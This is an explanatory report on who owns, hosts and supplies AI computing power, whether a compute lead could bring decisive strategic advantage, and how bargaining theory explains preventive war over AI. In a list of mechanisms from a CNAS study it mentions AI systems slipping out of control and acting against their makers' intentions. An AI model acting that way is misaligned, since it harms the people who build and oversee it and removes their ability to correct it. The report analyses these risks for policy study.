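# Concentrated computing power, conflict between rivals, and the restriction of access to advanced AI

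## Who controls the computing power behind AI?

The artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots, coding tools and software agents depends on very large numbers of specialised chips. A few companies, most of them American, own most of those chips. Could such a large share give its owner a reason to attack, coerce or shut out others, or give those others a reason to act against the owner before the gap widens?

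The worry is mainly about what the chips might produce in future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. If more computing power brings one country or company to either of these sooner, its rivals may fear that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcome on everyone else and keep doing so. A rival with that fear might consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop the other side from becoming stronger later, even though that side is not about to attack. An example is bombing a half-built data centre so that a competitor cannot train a better model in two years' time. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker strikes first because it believes the other side is about to strike,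 for example by bombing a data centre from which a competitor seems ready to launch a cyberattack that night.

### What compute is and how to measure it

In AI, "compute" means computing power, provided by chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. It is one of three technical inputs to an AI model. The other two are data and algorithms, which are the procedures a computer follows to learn from the data.

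Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes little compute, but a company with enough chips can run a great many copies of a model at once, so compute still matters after training ends. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between research and training and inference for around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, is the source of most public numbers on compute.

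Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is nearly useless for measuring computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the calculation divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI) per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million.

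The H100-equivalent is based on specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and software. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within American limits on sales to China. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Comparisons in H100-equivalents may therefore understate what China can do with its chips.

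News reports usually describe data centres in megawatts, which can be converted roughly into computing power. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its first cluster, from October 2025, held about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. Each counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the total at 278,000 H100-equivalents. It also gives the site's IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware, as 239 megawatts at that time, or about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By June 2026 the site had grown to 946 megawatts. The same ratio gives 1.10 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.11 million that Epoch AI reports. By late November the site had reached 1,246 megawatts and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's latest list.

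That ratio does not hold for other hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and only 81,000 H100-equivalents, under 480 per megawatt, because it runs on Huawei's less efficient chips. A government that compared the two countries' data centres by electricity alone would greatly overrate the Chinese ones. The power figures are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which add 20–50% to the power a site needs.

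### Who owns the chips

Control over computing power comes in four forms. A company can own chips. A government has authority over chips on its territory, whoever owns them. A developer can use chips it rents from someone else. Finally, the firms that make chips, or the governments with authority over those firms, can decide who gets new ones. A country or company may be strong in one of these forms and weak in another.

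Ownership is most concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" with very large fleets of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

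Governments own little of this computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large computing clusters, found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. So the "American compute" that a foreign government may fear belongs mostly to a handful of firms, which the US government can regulate.

### Where the chips are

A data centre's location determines which country's laws apply to it, which grid powers it and, in a war, which air defences cover it. As of May 2025, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing performance in the clusters covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China hosted 15%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and has since stopped updating it. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound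 because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

A newer estimate based on a different method gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records and domestic production, reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems reliable, but the Chinese share is harder to estimate, for reasons explained below.

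Most other countries have a very small share of AI computing power. The European Union has less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less compute than a single campus that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the buildout will shape who controls AI and how people use it, so they want democracies to pool their efforts. A Chinese official could accept the same premise and conclude that China is the one that should worry.

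### Who uses them

Companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability) often own very few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
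| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million were running. By that estimate, the five developers used a little under 40% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on sites such as Instagram.

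The frontier developers' share has probably risen since. Each year, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI supposed that the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everyone else, which would bring them to about 80% within five years. This may not happen, because well before then the two would be competing for nearly every new chip and could grow no faster than chip production.

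Renting computing power also makes an AI company dependent on its supplier, which may be a competitor. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, while Google's own laboratory, DeepMind, competes with Anthropic. During 2026, Anthropic also began renting capacity from SpaceXAI, another competitor. A supplier could use this dependence to put pressure on a rival without any government taking part.

### Why the figures for China disagree

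Published estimates of China's share run from 5% to about 14%, mostly because analysts count different things. The 5% figure includes chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of another 660,000 smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It draws on a tally of chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, and on an estimate of sales by the dealers who trade such chips inside China. Adding the median brings China's total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

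Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk puts this remote access at about a million H100-equivalents, the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. His total is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, based its estimate on the work that Chinese models need to do and also reached about 2.8 million. Zakaria and Corvino did not share their numbers until both had finished, though Corvino concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

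The difference between these counts matters in a conflict. The American government can press the owner of chips rented in Malaysia to end the contract, but chips in Inner Mongolia are beyond its reach. A Chinese planner who expected a crisis would therefore count 9% or less, rather than 14%.

### Who controls the supply

New chips pass through a very narrow set of hands, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces step by step:

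- Design: Nvidia accounts for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the remainder.
- Fabrication: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and also joins the processor and memory into the finished package.
- Lithography: ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features onto silicon.
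- Memory: three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.

The supply chain for AI chips is spread across countries very differently from the data centres that use them. South Korea hosts no major AI cluster, yet two of its companies could delay nearly everyone else's. The United States hosts almost three-quarters of the world's compute but relies on Taiwan, which China claims as its own, for the chips. A crisis over Taiwan might still hurt China more, because Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply as the United States.

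Scarcity gives the suppliers more leverage. By May 2026, chip production was limiting the whole AI buildout, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. When factories cannot meet demand, selling to one buyer means refusing another. China's alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

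### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

Governments that want to slow a rival's AI could try to restrict its data, its algorithms or its compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the classic case for choosing compute. Datasets and algorithms are very easy to copy, and the original owner still has them afterwards. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it, and only one user at a time can have its full capacity. Its performance is a number that inspectors can check. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, and analysts at Epoch AI now estimate the size of data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The chip supply chain also has few enough links that a handful of governments can control it, which makes export controls practical.

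A building the size of Colossus 2 is easy to find, but several hundred thousand H100-equivalents were apparently smuggled into China in smaller lots, and the upper end of the best available estimate is more than five times the lower end. Sastry and colleagues also warned that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute anyway. Controlling chips also doesn't control the spread of trained models. A trained model is a file of weights, and once a developer publishes that file, as with open-weight models, or a thief copies it, anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than training required.

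## Does more computing power give its holder power over others?

A rival has reason to fear someone else's chips only if the chips bring power. The argument that they do is that a developer with more compute can train better models and run more copies of them. The copies speed up research, including research on AI itself, which leads to even better models. Faster research and cheap machine labour then make a country richer, its cyberattacks more effective and its weapons better. In the extreme case, the country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every rival.

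Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and that its robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The evidence is good for the early steps of the argument but weaker for the later ones, and nuclear weapons are an obstacle to the last.

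### From chips to AI workers

For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to score better on tests of reasoning and mathematics. In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds this pattern across several orders of magnitude of training compute. But such a long trend reveals little about how much a single doubling of compute improves a model, and IAPS acknowledges that nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

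Some people argue that a shortage of chips actually helps developers by forcing them to write more efficient software. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, matched OpenAI's older GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that if having fewer chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs. A more efficient method also brings the most benefit to whoever has the most chips to run it on.

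The effect of compute on the number of copies is easier to work out. Take a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, about what Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025, and assume the following:

- Half the chips run AI workers. The other half train new models and run experiments.
- One worker is one copy of a model, and running it takes five H100-equivalents. This number is invented; the real one varies a great deal with the model, the software and the chip's memory.
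- In an hour, a worker gets as much done as a skilled employee would.
- Workers never stop, so each puts in 168 hours a week against a person's 40.

If each AI worker needs 5 chips, the 500,000 chips assigned to them can run 100,000 workers. Each works 4.2 times as many hours as a person, so together they replace about 420,000 employees. If the developer doubles its chips, it can use the new ones in several ways.

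| Use of the chips | AI workers | Chips for training and experiments, per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | 100,000 | 5 |
| Doubled, same split | 200,000 | 5 |
| Doubled, all new chips run workers | 300,000 | 1.7 |
| Doubled, same split, with a better model that needs 10 chips per copy | 100,000 | 10 |

Doubling the number of workers may not double the number of discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for results. For instance, if output grew with the square root of the number of workers, doubling the workforce would raise it by only 41%. AI research also requires chips for experiments, so a developer that uses every new chip to run extra workers leaves each worker with a third of the experimental capacity it had before. A rival with half the chips could run as many workers if its software needed half as many chips for each one.

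### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between the best models and those behind them gives a rough check on how much compute matters. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If capability depended on compute alone and each side's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing, China would be a little over two years behind.

Published measurements show that open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model scored 368 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score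 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Other ways of measuring give longer gaps. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put two recent Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, which analysed 17 tests, may help to explain the spread. It found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are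 probably the better guide.

Even ten months is well short of two years, so a country's share of compute is a poor predictor of how good its best model is. Amazon owns one of the world's largest fleets of chips, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Moonshot's. But Amazon rents much of its fleet to others and may have used little of it for Ergo.

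The measured gap does not show that compute hardly matters. A follower can shorten the gap by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets the follower copy some of what the leader has achieved but gives it no obvious way to get ahead, and it would stop working if the leader kept its best models to itself. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad that are not counted in China's share, so their real disadvantage in compute is smaller than seven to one. The comparison covers only public models. Leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, in which case the true gap is longer than the measured one.

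A company whose model is nearly as good as the leader's may still be able to run far fewer copies of it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), published in *Scientific American*, reports that Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. The company planned to publish the weights so that other firms could run the model on their own chips. In terms of the example above, Moonshot had a good worker but could not run many copies of it. A small share of compute seems to hurt a company most by limiting the number of copies it can run.

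### Would a lead in AI grow?

A large AI workforce might improve AI, and the better AI could then make further improvements faster, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that coding agents may already have begun an early form of it. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

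A lead could also reinforce itself through the economy. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled a leader and a follower in AGI. In the model, better technology makes wider use easier, the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware.

How much this matters depends on how long the follower stays behind. If two economies start equal and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade, which is roughly the future Aschenbrenner described. But if the second country gets the same technology a year late and then also grows 30% a year, it ends up about a fifth smaller than the first and stays that way. A delay of months, like today's, would leave a smaller gap. If growth itself keeps speeding up, a possibility that *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines,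 even a fixed delay leaves the follower relatively further behind every year. A country could pull away like this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, which might make its rivals more nervous because they would have nothing to protest.

The results of faster research also have to be put to use outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how soon the effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

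The political scientist James Fearon gives a military example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume. If an AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small design decisions and reorganise an army around the new weapon. At each stage, people with different interests and private information would have to agree. Fearon thinks the ability to do this depends more on a society and its government than on AGI. If so, a country that leads in AGI should gain an advantage first in software and cyberattack, and years later in ships and missiles. Its rivals would get some warning, though less if its factories were already largely automated.

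### How AGI could change national power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), deals with this stage of the argument directly. CNAS assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and proposes five mechanisms through which it could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- greater influence over the world's information
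- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale, where AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- knock-on political effects

The same AGI might increase a country's power through one mechanism and reduce it through another. Loss of control over the system could ruin the country that built it, and political upheaval at home could weaken a government that leads in every technical measure. The argument that computing power leads to dominance leaves out some of these risks.

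CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, a state might not be able to turn AGI into dominance at all. CNAS describes its analysis as informed speculation, which is fair, since nobody has seen a country try this with AGI.

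Fearon grants that a state able to find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the enemy's would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. But if both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could trust its own equipment, and commanders might become warier of starting a conflict. He also guesses that AI-guided weapons would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory.

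### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that AI could give one country power over all the others. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may bid more if it cares more about the stakes. On this view, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other, even with an economy ten times as large.

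An AI leader would therefore need to take away its rival's second strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered how it might do this in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and discussed the details in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The leader could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches in reply.

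The attacker has to find the weapons before destroying them. AI might pick out submarines by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes. But the ocean is vast and noisy, radar barely penetrates seawater, and a defender can play recorded submarine sounds underwater to confuse the search. Missile launchers that travel by road can hide under netting or among decoys. These countermeasures are cheap, and a country with much weaker AI could use them.

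The attacker must also find every target. If ten submarines are at sea and it has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Even at 99% each, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. No leader could test such an attack beforehand, so these probabilities would come from simulations.

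Communications are harder to judge, because AI may greatly improve cyberattacks and outsiders know little about the networks. States keep backups in case communications fail. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. Cutting communications might therefore only delay retaliation.

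Missile defence has to hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch, and tell them apart from decoys. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Fearon notes that a state could get around even a perfect shield by smuggling in small nuclear devices or sending them by underwater drone, and that Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo.

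According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a forthcoming paper by Coates also concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires many demanding technical conditions to be met at once.

### Could AI make the countermeasures too expensive?

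*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country can overwhelm its rival's missile defence by building more missiles. But if AI does the engineering and paperwork for one side only, that side's interceptors might cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, and the rival could no longer protect itself by building more. Pimpale thinks that, by the mid-2030s, the side with the AI advantage might be able to afford fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

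Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even that is optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so if AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them, which may be true of specialised satellite components. Still, a much richer country might not need a favourable cost ratio, since it could outspend its rival.

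Timing is a more serious problem for the argument that deterrence will hold, because the countermeasures work only if the threatened state has time to adopt them. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities leap ahead before others can respond, could change the calculation. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter, but it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Today's gap of months is too short for a leader to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors unseen, though a gap of several years, combined with automated factories, might be long enough.

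Deterrence between the large nuclear powers therefore looks likely to hold unless one of them gets much further ahead than anyone is now. If it holds, no country can gain a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, but one could still gain a good deal of power over others. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest must rely on an ally's arsenal or do without. Even a nuclear state would not risk its own destruction over every trade dispute or distant island. Fearon himself expects that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory at the margins, and mentions the possibility of China trying to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

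### Fear of dominance can matter even if dominance is impossible

Leaders will make decisions before anyone knows which side of this argument is right. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about how close AGI is, and about what would happen if a rival got there first, matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the United States expects this, regardless of Fearon's argument about nuclear submarines. CNAS argues that dominance would not follow automatically, but it still advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

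Patell and Guest warn that a government might accept a risk of nuclear escalation if it believed that a rival's AI threatened its country's survival. Rendall and colleagues say that unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Pimpale expects governments that come to doubt their deterrents to build more warheads, shorten the time allowed for decisions, rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, and target the AI and chip industries behind their rivals' lead. They could do all of this years before anyone had a satellite network that could find their submarines.

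## Why might a state attack a rival instead of bargaining with it?

War is expensive for everyone in it, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on something close to it without fighting. Fear of a rival's future strength is therefore not enough to explain an attack. Political scientists who treat war as a kind of bargaining ask what stops governments from reaching such a deal. The standard answers come from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006).

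### Why a deal should exist

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning a war against side B, and let c_A and c_B be the cost of war to each side as a share of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer peace at any split that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. The costlier the war, the wider this range. Because costs are measured against the stakes, the same war counts as a small cost for a government that believes its survival is in question and a ruinous one for a government arguing over a tariff.

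Even when power is unequal, there are still settlements that both sides would prefer to war. If one side had a 90% chance of winning the $100, war would be worth $70 to it and less than nothing to the other, so both would gain by settling for $80 and $20. America's roughly sevenfold lead over China in computing power should therefore give it better terms, but is not in itself a reason for war. Bargaining is more likely to fail when the two sides disagree about who would win or expect the balance of power to change.

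### When both sides expect to win

If each side in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could satisfy both. They could try to settle the disagreement by comparing their forces, but each has secrets and a motive to exaggerate. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japanese leaders knew far more than the Russians about how well their army would fight. The Russians had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

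AI could make this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One side may also have broken into the other's military networks, so that the victim enters a crisis with a false idea of its own strength. The intruder can't correct the mistake without revealing how it got in, and the victim would then fix the flaw.

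### The commitment problem

Bargaining can fail even if neither side has secrets. A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides, but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no court can enforce it. Suppose the United States expects to have far more capable AI than China in five years. It might sincerely promise not to use that advantage to extract concessions over Taiwan or trade. But by then China would have to accept harsher terms, and any American government would be tempted to ask for them.

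Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. This fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it alone caused the First World War.

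Powell argues that conflict over a prize that can't be divided is also a commitment problem. Some people would say the race to superintelligence is such a conflict, because only one country can be first. If war would give A a 60% chance of the prize, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. The lottery would fail because neither side could commit to accepting a loss instead of going to war.

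Powell also worked out how large a shift in power has to be. The rising side can offer everything there is to share today. For later, it can credibly offer only what remains after it has taken as much as it could win by force. If the total is less than the declining side could win by fighting now, the declining side fights. In his simplest case, with very patient states and a war that destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, this happens when

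Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the shift must be larger than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

### A worked example

Powell's formula assumes that everyone knows the shift is coming. With AI nobody does, so the following example adds doubt:

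- One unit of value is at stake today and another later.
- The rising side would win a war today with a chance of 0.3. Its chance later is 0.9 if the shift happens and still 0.3 if it doesn't.
- A war today settles who gets both units. War costs the declining side c, whenever it happens.
- If the declining side waits, it can receive at most the whole of today's unit. Later it gets only what a war would then be worth to it, and never less than zero.

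Suppose c = 0.1. The declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning both units if it attacks today, so attacking is worth 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it gets 1 today and later gets whatever a war would be worth to it then, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 if the shift happens and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it doesn't. If q is the probability it assigns to the shift, waiting is worth 1 + 0.6 × (1 − q). This equals 1.3 when q is 50%, so the declining side attacks if it thinks the shift is more likely than not.

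| Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking today | Value of waiting | Attacks if its belief in the shift exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.6 × (1 − q) | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 + 0.5 × (1 − q) | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1 + 0.4 × (1 − q) | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 + 0.3 × (1 − q) | Never |

For costs (c) from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.7 − c). It reaches 100% at a cost of 0.4, where attacking is worth exactly the one unit that the declining side could have today in peace, so even certainty gives it no reason to fight.

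Some of the example's simplifications make war look too likely. The most important is the assumption that a war today settles everything. Bombing a data centre would not do that, because the owner could rebuild. If fighting settled only today's unit and the shift then went ahead, attacking would be worth 0.7 − c today, which is always less than the whole unit available in peace, so the declining side would never attack. Now suppose the declining side is certain that the shift is coming but unsure whether a war would also settle the later unit. With c at 0.1, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of a decisive result is more than 57%. That threshold rises to 86% when c is 0.3.

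The example also assumes that the rising side takes everything it can in the second period. Powell allows for a more generous deal, in which the rising side keeps only what a war would be worth to it. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, the declining side would then get 0.3 in the second period. Waiting would be worth 1.3 to the declining side and attacking 1.2, so it would not attack even if it were certain of the shift.

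Other omissions make war look less likely than it is. No government would give up everything in dispute for a few years of peace. If the declining side could get only 0.8 of today's unit, its threshold at a cost of 0.1 would fall from 50% to 17%. Leaders may also care more about their own position than about their country's. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in power.

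The timing of the shift also matters. If the example runs for ten periods, with one unit in each, c at 0.1 and a shift that is certain to come, attacking at the start is worth 6.9. Waiting is worth only 1.8 if the shift comes after the first period, but 8.1 if it comes after the eighth, because the rising side then has eight periods in which to make concessions in return for peace. An AI that transformed military power within months would leave very little time for such concessions.

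### Striking first, and bargaining over chips

Commitment problems can also lead to a pre-emptive attack. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Suppose a country would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if its rival did. No peaceful split is safe from a surprise attack unless the two sides' combined losses from fighting would equal at least 30% of the value of what is in dispute, the difference between those odds. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a government that keeps negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and lets its rival do so instead.

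A cyberattack that disables a rival's data centres or command systems would probably work best as a surprise, so advanced AI could create pressure to attack first. But Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such an advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war.

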